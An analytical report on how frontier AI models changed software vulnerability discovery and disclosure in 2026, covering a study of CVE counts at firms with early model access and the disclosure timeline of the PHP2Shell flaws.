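The current terms have done least to address complaints from individual researchers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that some of them say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who run open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's own figure of 2 percent supports their complaint for advanced work. Anthropic's lowest tier lets an individual check whether a flaw is real, but developing an exploit requires Red Team Access, which is available only to organisations. Someone who works alone and needs a full working exploit to convince a doubtful software maker can join an approved firm or download an open-weight model, which requires no approval.

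## What early access did for the firms that had it

Outsiders can use public records to check part of Anthropic's case for giving its partners a head start. They can compare companies that had Mythos Preview with companies that didn't, because CVE records show whose software had a flaw and when the flaw became public, and other sources often name who found it.

The total number of serious software flaws disclosed rose steeply. *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted about 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws published in June by 21 major software makers and open-source projects, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. A later Epoch AI count (2026) raised the earlier record from about 440 to 490 a month and found about 2,500 serious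 flaws in July, five times the revised record.

Counts of published flaws rose almost everywhere. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers every organisation that issues CVE records, shows 5,649 new records of all severities in April and 17,223 in November. Public models were also improving, and more people were looking for flaws. Microsoft and Google would probably have published more flaws in 2026 even without Mythos, so comparing their counts before and after they gained access can't show how much access added.

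### Thirteen firms with the model and 267 without

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, looked for companies that could not have had the model and identified Chinese firms. In September 2025 Anthropic had extended its ban on Chinese customers to any company with majority Chinese ownership, wherever it operates, so no Chinese firm could join Glasswing in April or when it expanded in June. Anthropic's terms also excluded Russian firms, but few of them publish CVE records.

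Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, counts thirteen firms as having early access: the eleven partners that Anthropic named in April, Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. He compares them with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. The Chinese firms could use Chinese AI models, which were weaker at this work. The study therefore measures the advantage of Mythos over the tools that the other firms had, not over having no AI.

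His data contain all 176,384 CVE records published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. The main comparison runs from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch.

The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a Glasswing firm goes from 20 published flaws a month to 60, while a Chinese firm goes from 4 to 6. The Chinese firm grew by half without Mythos. If the Glasswing firm would also have grown by half, it would have reached 30, so access doubled its count from 30 to 60. Mosk makes this comparison for all 280 firms at once, with the equation

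log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

Here N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect removes anything that changed for every firm in the same month. "Access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it got the model and 0 otherwise, so β is the extra growth in published flaws that came with the model. The logarithm means the equation compares proportional growth, and adding 1 keeps firms in the data in months when they publish no flaws. The result depends on the assumption that, without Glasswing, the number of published flaws would have grown at the same proportional rate in both groups.

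### More flaws, and more serious ones

Mosk's estimate of β is 0.784, which means that the Glasswing firms published about 120 percent more flaws than they otherwise would have. The average firm had published 29 a month before the launch, so the increase is about 36 per firm each month. High-impact flaws, whose potential damage scores above the median, rose by about 150 percent, or 23 more per firm each month.

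Models are especially good at finding memory errors like the one in our invented router, because a crash confirms them. Mosk therefore checked whether the firms had also found more flaws of other kinds. Missing permission checks and similar errors, which a reviewer can recognise only by understanding what the software is supposed to do, also roughly doubled. The typical wait between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change, so the firms were not just clearing out old reports.

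The size of the effect depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Rise in the Glasswing firms' published flaws |
|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms (main estimate) | about 120% |
| Chinese firms plus nine Russian firms | about 120% |
| Only 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | about 90% |
| Chinese firms, allowing the Glasswing firms their own long-run growth trend | about 100% |
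| Chinese firms, separating out the effect of Claude Opus 4.6 | about 60% |
| 26 large firms outside China, up to May only | about 40% |
| Chinese firms, with an imaginary launch in April 2025 | none |

Chinese firms could not use any of Anthropic's models, including Opus 4.6, which went on public sale in February. Some of the 120 percent may therefore come simply from being able to buy Anthropic's models. The 60 percent probably slightly understates Mythos's contribution, because partners were already using it in March and the calculation attributes some of that month's growth to Opus.

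The 40 percent is probably also too low. Mosk had to stop this comparison in May, because any of the 26 firms might have been among the 150 unnamed organisations that joined in June. In those first two months, the gap with the Chinese firms was also still small. Some of the 26 may have been among the more than 40 unnamed organisations that Anthropic gave the model to in April. Cloudflare, an internet company that Mosk treats as a firm without access, seems to be one of them, because Anthropic used it on 22 May as an example of what partners had found with Mythos Preview. Including firms that had the model in the comparison group makes the model look less useful than it is.

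The change also varied widely between firms. Google's published flaws rose from 70 a month before the launch to 671 a month between June and September, and Microsoft's rose from 100 to 592. The Linux Foundation's barely changed, from 8.9 to 9.5. The equation gives each firm equal weight, so the result does not depend on Google alone. When Mosk dropped each firm in turn, the estimate stayed at about 100 percent or more.

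The best evidence that Mythos itself caused the increase comes from the firms' own security teams, who had the model. Their credited finds rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32. But finds credited to individual researchers with no stated employer, most of whom could not have had the model, also rose, from 11 to 33. Better public models or greater interest in these firms' products could explain that part of the increase.

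### Whether repairs slowed down

Mosk found that the Glasswing firms did not slow down relative to other software makers in fixing flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to the makers and records the dates. Mosk tested this because a company that suddenly finds twice as many flaws might take longer to fix each one. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Mosk also found that Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE, which package open-source software for users, continued to ship fixes for the Glasswing firms' flaws in a median of one day.

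Both tests leave out flaws that nobody has fixed or published. The Zero Day Initiative normally publishes its advisory once the maker has shipped a fix, so a report that has sat in a queue since April would not appear. A firm could fix some flaws at its usual speed while its backlog of untouched ones grows, and Mosk acknowledges that this may be happening.

### Outside researchers moved to other code

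People who earn bounties by searching Google's or Apple's software for flaws now had to compete with those companies' own teams, who had a much better tool. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams credited with finding at least one flaw published in 2024, and measured how much of each one's work that year was on the Glasswing firms' code.

After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on that code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it than one who had not worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China, allowing for their earlier output. Researchers were just as likely to be active in a given month as before, so they appear to have changed targets rather than given up.

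Most researchers get credit for only a few flaws, so for one person a 57 percent drop is small, about one fewer credit every two years. The decline may have begun before Mythos, because the figures were already slowly falling in 2025. Credits do not show what researchers earned or how many hours they worked.

Other outsiders took their place. The number of flaws in the Glasswing firms' code credited only to people who had no credit in 2024 quadrupled. So many newcomers would probably not have succeeded if the firms' own teams had left little to find. The newcomers may have been using public AI models on code that the established researchers searched by hand, but Mosk's data can't show whether they did.

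### Why a smaller share of flaws led to attacks

After the launch, the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds compared with the Chinese firms, although the extra published flaws could have led to more attacks. Before the launch, that share was about 1.4 percent.

This does not mean that attacks fell by two thirds. Suppose companies publish 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4 percent. If the companies later publish 2,500 and attackers again exploit 14, the share falls to 0.56 percent, but customers face attacks through just as many flaws.

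Mosk's counts follow this pattern. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. These counts are enough to rule out a doubling of attacks, but too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones also fell across the whole industry, where most companies had no access to Mythos. It went from 1.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 1.4 percent a year later, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026).

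The number of exploited flaws did not change, which is fairly good news because the firms published hundreds more flaws a month. Attackers did not visibly take advantage of the additional flaws, though they may do so later. The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the number at the 26 large firms outside China, which makes attacks easier against anyone who patches late.

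Most of the fall in the share came from zero-days, which Mosk defines more narrowly than usual as flaws with evidence of an attack on or before the day the CVE record appeared. The chance that a Glasswing flaw was already in use when it became public fell by about 70 percent compared with Chinese firms, and by about 60 percent compared with the large firms elsewhere. This suggests that the extra flaws were mostly ones that attackers had not yet started to use, which is the stage at which defenders most want to find them.

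The fall in the share of zero-days does not show that anyone prevented an attack. The number of zero-days stayed at about four a month. Companies often learn of a zero-day because somebody notices an attack, whereas a team that finds a flaw by scanning code has usually seen no attack, so more scanning would have lowered the share almost automatically. If Mythos is removing flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. Six months is too soon to see this, since most of the zero-days used in that time were probably prepared before the launch.

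Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share suggestive rather than established. The fall is statistically clear after one month but not three when compared with the Chinese firms, and after three months but not one when compared with the other large firms. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also emerges a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for the Glasswing firms, so a study of the first three months will miss many attacks on Chinese products.

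### How many of the flaws found have makers patched?

Mosk can count only the flaws that became public. The 13 firms had 36 extra flaws each per month, or about 470 in total. That is far fewer than the 10,000 or more serious flaws that Anthropic and its partners had found by 22 May.

The two measures can differ widely. Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious, but Mosk's data contain no published flaws for Cloudflare in April or May and about one a month after that. A company that repairs a service on its own computers often has no reason to issue a CVE record, because customers have nothing to install. Some of the 10,000 flaws have therefore probably been fixed without a public record, and others are probably still unfixed. Anthropic did not report how many had been patched when it gave its total.

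Anthropic publishes figures on patching for the open-source code that it searches itself. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 6 percent. By 2 November, the date of the latest count, they had patched 629, or 12 percent of the flaws reported by then. In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low figure: most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and volunteers were so overloaded that a few had asked the company to slow down. The reports from the spring are now more than 90 days old, so the first reason no longer applies to them.

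Anthropic's critics cite a lower number of fixed flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September. The ledger lists individual findings and withholds most details until the disclosure period ends, which is probably why it shows fewer fixes than the 629 on the dashboard. VulnCheck, which sells data on flaws, also found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in the ledger.

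The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94 percent of reviewed findings that outside firms confirmed include duplicates and real flaws that a maintainer sees no need to fix. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, the curl maintainer, had assessed 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. He decided that 19 were not security flaws and that six were low severity. Curl is one project, and it has already been searched heavily for flaws, but its volunteers still had to read every report.

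The security writer Bruce Schneier objects that outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the results. "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand," he wrote in response to the May figures (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws. As a partial check on its open-source findings, it publishes a digital fingerprint of each report it has sent or plans to send, so that anyone can later confirm that the company did not alter the report. The fingerprints do not cover what partners find in their own products, so outsiders cannot use them to check the figure of 10,000.

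Repairs go much faster when a company searches its own code. Anthropic counted more than 2,100 flaws patched in the first three weeks of Claude Security, its scanner for business customers. The scanner was then using Opus 4.7, a public model weaker than Mythos. The customers, who had paid engineers, patched about twenty times as many flaws in those three weeks as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by the same date. For a company outside Glasswing, hiring people to make repairs may matter more than getting the best model.

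### Firms without access, and organisations that only use software

Firms outside Glasswing fell behind in finding their own flaws, and the researchers who moved to their code made up little of the difference. Mosk identifies 981 outside researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on the Glasswing firms' code. Before the launch, they each averaged 0.02 flaws a month in the code of other firms outside China. Afterward their rate was two and a half times as high, which adds roughly 30 flaws a month in total, spread over thousands of companies, compared with about 470 more a month at the thirteen Glasswing firms.

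The gap was not necessarily permanent. Oracle, which Mosk counts among the 26 large firms without launch access, published 28 flaws per month before April and 719 per month from June to September. It may have joined Glasswing or used another developer's model, but the public data don't show which. Chinese firms could not gain access through a later expansion. Mosk compares Anthropic's rule to an export control set by a private company. The rule also affects people outside China. For example, a hospital in Spain that buys Lenovo computers depends on how well Lenovo can search its own software for flaws.

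Mosk acknowledges that Chinese law could distort his main comparison. Since 2021, software makers there have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. If the authorities had begun holding flaws back in April 2026, the Glasswing firms would have looked better than they were. Mosk found no sign of this. After the launch, Chinese makers published 62 of their own flaws a month, up from 46, and the share published through independent bodies hardly changed. He can't rule out that the authorities kept some flaws out of every public database.

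The study provides much less evidence about hospitals, utilities and small operators. Anthropic chose some of the largest and best-staffed software makers in the world, and a water company with two IT employees could not expect the same results from the same model. Such organisations mostly use software that others write, so they benefit only when they install the patches, and Mosk does not observe whether they do. The extra discoveries also give them more patches to install. A hospital that runs Microsoft products had to keep up with fixes for nearly six times as many flaws between June and September as before the launch, though not every flaw affects every customer.

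Counts of published flaws can also miss the benefit to an operator that did get the model. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the thirteen firms, and Mosk's data contain no published flaw for it since January 2024. The data do not show whether it repaired hundreds of errors in its payment systems or none. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped an unnamed partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, a benefit that CVE records would not include.

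The utilities and healthcare organisations that joined in June could have supplied some of the missing evidence, but their names are not public, so nobody outside Anthropic can compare them with similar organisations that were left out. To allow a study of these operators, Anthropic could give the list to an independent researcher in confidence, along with the dates when members gained access and installed their patches.

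## The PHP flaws of October 2026: who was told, and when

PHP is a free programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites, including many government ones. On 21 October 2026, its developers released patches for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a web server without a password. Several governments switched off some of their websites that day. Researchers using AI models had privately reported the danger ten weeks earlier. CVE records show when a flaw became public, but not who knew about it before then. For these two flaws, the people who kept the secret later described much of that period.

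### A repair that stalled for two years

The PHP Foundation, a small organisation, pays for much of the work on PHP. At the end of 2025, it had eleven contracted developers (some part-time), an executive director sponsored by the software company JetBrains, and eight volunteer board members (PHP Foundation, 2026). It contributed about 42 percent of that year's changes to the core of the language.

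In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside audit in years, and the developers fixed everything it identified, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). During those repairs, a developer under contract to the Foundation saw signs of another error, in how PHP behaves when it runs short of memory. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* explains that the error stayed unfixed because nobody knew a way to attack it, clearer problems were waiting, and every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or forcing changes on the people who maintain PHP's add-ons. The security team wanted to agree on one approach but couldn't. In a statement quoted in ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026), the Foundation blamed a structural failure in its decision-making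 and resources.

The Foundation expanded its security team in 2026 and began examining PHP with Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak Red. It also asked Calif, a Californian security firm, for an audit. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* reports that Calif started on 30 July with OpenAI's tools and that OpenAI paid for the audit.

### Who found the flaws

News reports credited different companies. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* names Wiz, a security company that Google owns, while many headlines named OpenAI. But OpenAI's own account, reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, agrees with the Foundation's statement. On 11 August, Ryan Austin of Calif reported that attackers could use the error from 2024 to run commands on a server. OpenAI's researchers independently reported the same cause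 later that day. On 24 August, Wiz reported another line of attack, and on 18 September, OpenAI added more.

Calif was therefore the first to show that the error was dangerous, though the Foundation's developer had seen signs of it two years before. OpenAI supplied both the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and one of the independent reports. The consultant Daniel Card points out in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a human at Calif still decided where to look.

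Two teams found the same error on the same day, and a third found another way to attack PHP within two weeks. Wiz also used GPT-5.6 Sol, along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's general-purpose model, not one of its special security versions. Another skilled team with a comparable model could have made the same discovery that month without telling anyone.

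### Ten weeks of secrecy

The patch came 71 days after the first report because it required major changes to PHP's engine. Most website owners get PHP from a Linux distribution or a hosting company, which, like the company in our router example, has to adapt and test a patch before its customers can install it. The PHP project's news page, *PHP 8.6.0 RC5 available for testing* (2026), confirms that Linux distributions received the patches in advance. Amazon, Cloudflare, Microsoft and other large companies prepared ways to detect or block attacks on sites that could not be patched immediately.

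OpenAI says that it led this coalition, and it has since proposed a procedure based on the experience. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes the steps. The maintainers and finders would first confirm the flaw and build a fix. They would then tell organisations that need time to prepare, followed by governments and a wider group of distributors and operators. After the public release, they would help people install the patch. The organisers would choose early recipients by their protective role, how long they need and whether they can handle sensitive information. Maintainers would have the final say.

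These criteria make sense because telling one large hosting company can protect many customers. They also mean that large suppliers hear first, as in the access programmes. A small host that runs its own servers would probably learn of the flaw at the same time as everyone else, including attackers.

### Which governments knew

Before 21 October, OpenAI and its partners contacted CISA, two White House bodies (the Super Intelligence Force and the Office of the National Cyber Director) and partners abroad. Help Net Security gives no dates and does not name the foreign partners, so a Dutch member of parliament could not tell from this list whether the Dutch government had weeks or only hours to prepare.

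Several agencies were unprepared for the news. The Dutch national cyber security centre took its own site offline, and so did Australia's signals agency, whose site carried its advice on the flaws. They may not have known about the flaws beforehand, or they may have known but had no patch they could install. Either way, warning a government early helps little unless the people who run its websites can act on the warning.

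No public rule clearly required OpenAI, Calif or Wiz to tell a government in August. The European duty that began in September requires software makers to report flaws that attackers are already using, and it doesn't cover those who find unused flaws. OpenAI's policy allows the company to inform agencies but doesn't require it to. PHP promises in its instructions to keep reports private until publication. The finders and maintainers could therefore choose whether to tell governments, and which ones.

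Intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws secret for their own use, as the NSA did before WannaCry, and a duty to tell every government would have given two serious flaws to agencies that might have used them. But without such a duty, a private company decides which countries can prepare. A fair compromise would be to tell the defensive agencies of many countries on the same date, shortly before release, and to publish that date afterwards.

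### The last 24 hours

The Foundation had planned to release patches for the flaws at 14:00 UTC on 22 October, but information about them leaked two days earlier. The times below come mainly from Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), which summarises the Foundation's account. The details on Cloudflare come from The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Whose action |
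|---|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers spread on forums and social media, with a wrong release time and severity score but no technical details | A consultant outside the project, and other people |
| 19:30 | A public notice announces two critical flaws and moves the release forward by a day | PHP project |
| About 20:00 | A video of a working attack appears online. Copies keep circulating after its removal | Calif, by mistake |
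| 21 October, about 05:00 | Filters begin to protect Cloudflare's customers, including those who pay nothing | Cloudflare |
| 07:41 | Ready-built software containing the fix appears online | Chainguard, a security company |
| 14:00 | Patches for the four supported versions of PHP come out | PHP project |

The public warning came on the evening of 20 October in Europe, when it was already the 21st in Japan, and gave administrators about 18 hours to prepare. The Foundation could have released the patches at once, but many distributors would not have had their versions ready. It could also have kept to 22 October and left people to guess at the flaws for another day. Bringing the release forward by one day was a reasonable compromise given what the Foundation knew at 19:30, half an hour before the video came out.

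The consultant has apologised. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that a contact, repeating what somebody else had said, told the consultant there was no embargo (an agreement to keep quiet until a set time). Details like this are easy to lose when a message is passed on. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) had warned in August that GitHub's private form for security reports has no field for an embargo or a disclosure date.

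Chainguard deliberately released the patch early, though it had received it in advance on the understanding that it would wait. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that he had consulted several other researchers first, and that he released the fix to everyone, not just customers. The video was already circulating by then, so waiting also carried risks. But the Foundation was right to object, because most PHP users could not install Chainguard's version, while any attacker could inspect it to see what had changed. Cloudflare had protected its customers more than two hours earlier with filters that ran on its own machines, which revealed less to attackers.

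It has few ways to punish such a breach, however. It can criticise the company, as it did, or exclude it next time. Exclusion would mostly hurt the company's customers, who would get their patches later.

### Volunteers and old versions

The official patches covered PHP 8.2 and later. According to Protos, 27 percent of PHP sites still ran version 7 and another 7.7 percent ran version 5. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* puts the share on unsupported versions much higher, at 73 percent. Many of the sites on old versions belonged to people who had not touched them for years.

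The PHP security team made an exception and published basic source-code fixes for versions 7.4 to 8.1. To use them, a site owner needed to know how to build PHP from that code. Ondřej Surý, a Czech developer who works on the Debian version of Linux, prepared packages that ordinary administrators could install, covering versions as old as 5.6. Two Linux suppliers also adapted the fixes, and commercial firms offered patches to customers with extended support contracts. Surý had no public duty to prepare the packages, and the Czech embassy in Dublin thanked him online. Some government websites may well have depended on his work, although nobody had planned it as part of a government response.

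### Switching off government websites

National agencies decided what to tell the public once the warning was out. The NSA advised anyone who could not patch immediately to consider taking PHP systems offline, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, posted a warning on X.

Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution. Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) lists others that went offline, including DigiD, which Dutch residents use to prove their identity online, and the Paris police prefecture's site, which closed at the request of the French cyber agency. Belgium's foreign ministry closed its sites although the national cyber security centre had recorded no attacks on Belgian sites. Finland, Germany and the Czech Republic also took some sites down.

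Some specialists later told ITPro that the threat had been overblown. The agencies had to decide before they had those assessments, when a video of a working attack was circulating and the official patch would not arrive until the afternoon. Closing an information page for a day does little harm. Closing DigiD blocks people from public services, but a break-in there could have been far worse. The shutdowns were sensible for those few hours, but became harder to justify for any site that stayed closed long after its patch was available.

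The reporter at @IT thought Takaichi's post was of practical use because it let company directors who had never heard of PHP see why their engineers wanted to interrupt a service in the middle of the night.

### Attacks before and after the patch

Someone outside the circle may have known about the flaws before the leak. Amazon detected an attempt to exploit them on about 17 October, four days before they became public, according to *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, a Hindustan Times column by Goldstein, a Vanderbilt University researcher. Mint's *PHP2Shell vulnerability* reports that Amazon did not know how the attackers had learned of the flaws. A member of the circle could have leaked the details, or the attackers could have found the flaws themselves.

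The public accounts do not establish when Amazon recognised the attempt for what it was. The timing matters because the PHP project's notice reserved the right to release the patches early if the project saw evidence of attacks. If Amazon understood the attempt on the 17th and told the project, the project took a serious risk by keeping the planned date. If Amazon recognised it only later, by searching old records after it had the details, nobody had a warning to act on.

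Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, and then millions. Most failed. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the criminals followed by Hunt.io, a firm that tracks attackers, did not seem to have built a working tool by the evening of 22 October. Three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet.

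Some of those few cases were serious. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* reports that suspected China-linked hackers used PHP2Shell to enter a network affiliated with the US government, and that another security firm had identified dozens of compromised firewalls. More break-ins may come to light, because a careful intruder can stay hidden for months.

Censys, a company that scans the internet, first estimated that 45.7 million of 119 million PHP installations were vulnerable. According to its data, more than half of the exposed servers still had no patch in mid-November. The count is rough because some repaired old versions keep their original version number and so look unpatched, and 62 percent of the servers do not reveal a version.

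### What a deadline would have done

PHP had no fixed date for publication when the first reports arrived in August. The three largest AI developers disagree on whether there should be one. The table applies their rules to a report made on 11 August, though Google's deadlines come from its Project Zero team and did not apply to Wiz's report.

| Rule | Date on which the finder could publish | Main exception |
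|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Zero, 90 days (rule in 2026) | 9 November | Two more weeks if a patch is nearly ready. Seven days in total if attackers are already using the flaw |
| Google's Project Zero, 60 days (from February 2027) | 10 October | The 2026 extension, if it still applied, would move this to 24 October |
| Google's Project Zero, 30 days (from January 2028) | 10 September | The same extension would move this to 24 September |
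| Anthropic, 30 days for serious flaws (from January 2027) | 10 September | Anthropic reserves the right to depart from its deadlines |
| OpenAI | No date | It usually waits for the maker's consent, but may inform governments without it |

The patches came out on 21 October. Under a strict 30-day deadline, the finder could have published six weeks earlier, while the maintainers were still rebuilding part of PHP's engine. OpenAI's approach avoided this. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI expected coordinated disclosure to become a necessary practice as AI systems improved. Its policy covers flaws in open-source and commercial software, whether a model or a person finds them.

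Keeping a flaw secret for longer does not automatically make users safer. The Foundation's developer saw signs of the error in 2024, but no outsider was threatening to publish, and the repair stalled. It moved quickly only after Calif had shown a working attack. The case supports having some deadline, with extensions for maintainers who are visibly making progress, but not a 30-day limit for every serious flaw.

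Anthropic also publishes hashes of its reports, the digital fingerprints described in the last section. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Changing even a comma in the document changes the hash completely, and it is impractical to reconstruct an unknown report from its hash. If Calif and OpenAI had each posted a hash of their report on 11 August, they could have released the original reports after the patch, and anyone could have recalculated the hashes to confirm that both companies had written those reports by that date.

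A hash can later expose a developer's delay in reporting a flaw. If the developer posts a hash of its report in March and tells the maintainer in September, an inspector who sees the report can confirm the six-month delay. This works only for findings the developer chose to hash, and only if the developer eventually discloses the report. The hash doesn't help anyone protect a server, because it reveals nothing about the flaw.

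### Hundreds of flaws and a few maintainers

A deadline works only if the maintainer has time to give each report some attention. Suppose a volunteer can repair one flaw a week and a model finds 100 serious ones in the project. If the AI developer sends all the reports at once with a 30-day deadline, the volunteer will have repaired about four when it expires, and the developer may publish the other 96. If the developer sends one report a week instead, the volunteer can meet every deadline. But the last report then arrives almost two years after the first, and until then the developer knows about flaws that the volunteer doesn't.

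In the second case the developer can meet every deadline it has promised while holding dozens of unreported flaws, because each deadline is counted from the day it sends the report. Anthropic's practice of agreeing a pace with maintainers has this weakness, though it is easier on them than sending everything at once. Sending the most severe flaws first helps only if the finder can tell which ones they are. In 2024 the PHP error would probably have ranked low, since nobody knew how to exploit it.

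Related reports also complicate a repair. The PHP team was already working on the fix when it received a report of a new line of attack on 24 August and more on 18 September. A patch rushed out to meet a deadline of 10 September might have missed some of these lines of attack and would have shown attackers where to look.

PHP's security team also had many other reports to read. Between July and October it published 15 CVE records and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. In the wider PHP community, people maintain many add-on projects in their spare time. In its guide, the Foundation tells these maintainers to answer quickly, even if they have no news yet, and to promise only a date they can keep.

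AI developers can reduce the load on maintainers by checking findings before they send them. OpenAI started Patch the Planet, the programme behind Calif's audit, to do this. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, each engagement begins with a consultation with the maintainer. Security engineers then review the model's findings and help write and test patches. The security firm Trail of Bits committed its whole security research staff to the first phase. According to SecurityWeek, more than 30 projects had joined by June, including curl and the programming languages Go and Python.

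Tech Edition's *OpenAI launches Patch the Planet to strengthen open-source software security* reports that Trail of Bits worked with 19 projects in the first week and found hundreds of genuine bugs. It singled out 51 as notable security issues, and 19 of those already had fixes, a much higher share than the 12 percent of Anthropic's reported flaws that maintainers had patched by November. The comparison favours OpenAI's programme because it sets one week of selected findings against thousands of reports across all of open source. Still, it is consistent with the idea that maintainers can use a report more easily when it comes with a patch and an engineer's help.

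The PHP Foundation tried something similar with its own staff. The foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes how an engineer prepared demonstrations of possible flaws that a model had found in other PHP projects. The maintainers decided whether each one mattered and when to publish, and nearly all of them welcomed the help. They could talk to someone from their own community who did not work for the company that made the model.

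Akrites, the emergency team that several AI developers and cloud companies helped found in June, could offer such help to more projects. A permanent team would also have a tested list of contacts and would not have to assemble a coalition during each emergency. It would still depend on the companies that fund it, unless governments also funded it and helped decide which projects came first.

### Success or luck

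OpenAI has good reason to treat the case as a success. The Foundation asked for an audit, the finders reported privately, distributors had time to prepare, and so far attackers have broken into few systems compared with the millions exposed. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, expects a couple of frightening years but thinks clearing out old flaws will leave the internet safer.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, gave a different reason for calm in the same Reuters report in The Indian Express, arguing that the flaws AI models find tend to be exotic and difficult for attackers to use. PHP2Shell fits his description fairly well, because an attack that worked in a demonstration often failed on a real server. If he is right, the doubling in disclosed flaws this year greatly overstates the growth in danger. But models also help attackers use difficult flaws. Wiz's researcher Sagi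 Tzadik said that the PHP error had gone unfixed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one."

Attackers also work faster now. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, said in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that a demonstration of an attack used to take a month or two to appear, and another month or two to reach criminals' toolkits. Each step now takes hours or days. A flaw that few attackers can exploit in October can therefore be in common use by Christmas, when many servers will still be unpatched.

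Goldstein calls the outcome "luck, not a system." He notes that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, and that a criminal who finds the next such flaw will not report it. The same-day discovery in August is better evidence for his view than the later attacks are. Once models could find the PHP error, several teams found it almost immediately, and those who knew about it then kept it secret for ten weeks, unable to tell whether anyone hostile had also found it. The discovery itself owed less to luck, because Calif was looking at the Foundation's request.

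Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, is more suspicious of the companies. She argues that OpenAI's announcement on 21 October drew attention far beyond the security community while volunteers were still struggling with patches. She also argues that AI developers can profit from selling protection against dangers their own products increase. The announcement probably made the day harder for some volunteers, but the CVE numbers, the video and the NSA's warning were already public, and many site owners needed to hear about the patch.

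The best chance to avoid the emergency came in 2024, before any AI developer was involved. Someone with the money and authority to choose between the competing repairs could have removed the first flaw while it was still a curiosity. The Foundation has since reached the same conclusion about itself. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*, the Foundation's security team can now settle disputes by majority vote and is changing its procedures so that leaders hear about difficult problems sooner. The Foundation has also asked the companies and governments that rely on PHP for steady funding. Its 19 November release, part of the regular four-week cycle, fixed 18 flaws with CVE records and more than 100 other bugs, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*.

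## Routers, phones and industrial devices that are hard to patch

The owner of a PHP website could install the patch the afternoon it came out, but a hospital with an old heating controller may wait much longer. The controller's maker has to adapt the patch first, and then an engineer has to install it, perhaps with the heating off. In November 2026 the security firm Forescout reported that AI models had found dozens of new flaws in the software inside such devices, at a cost of a couple of thousand dollars.

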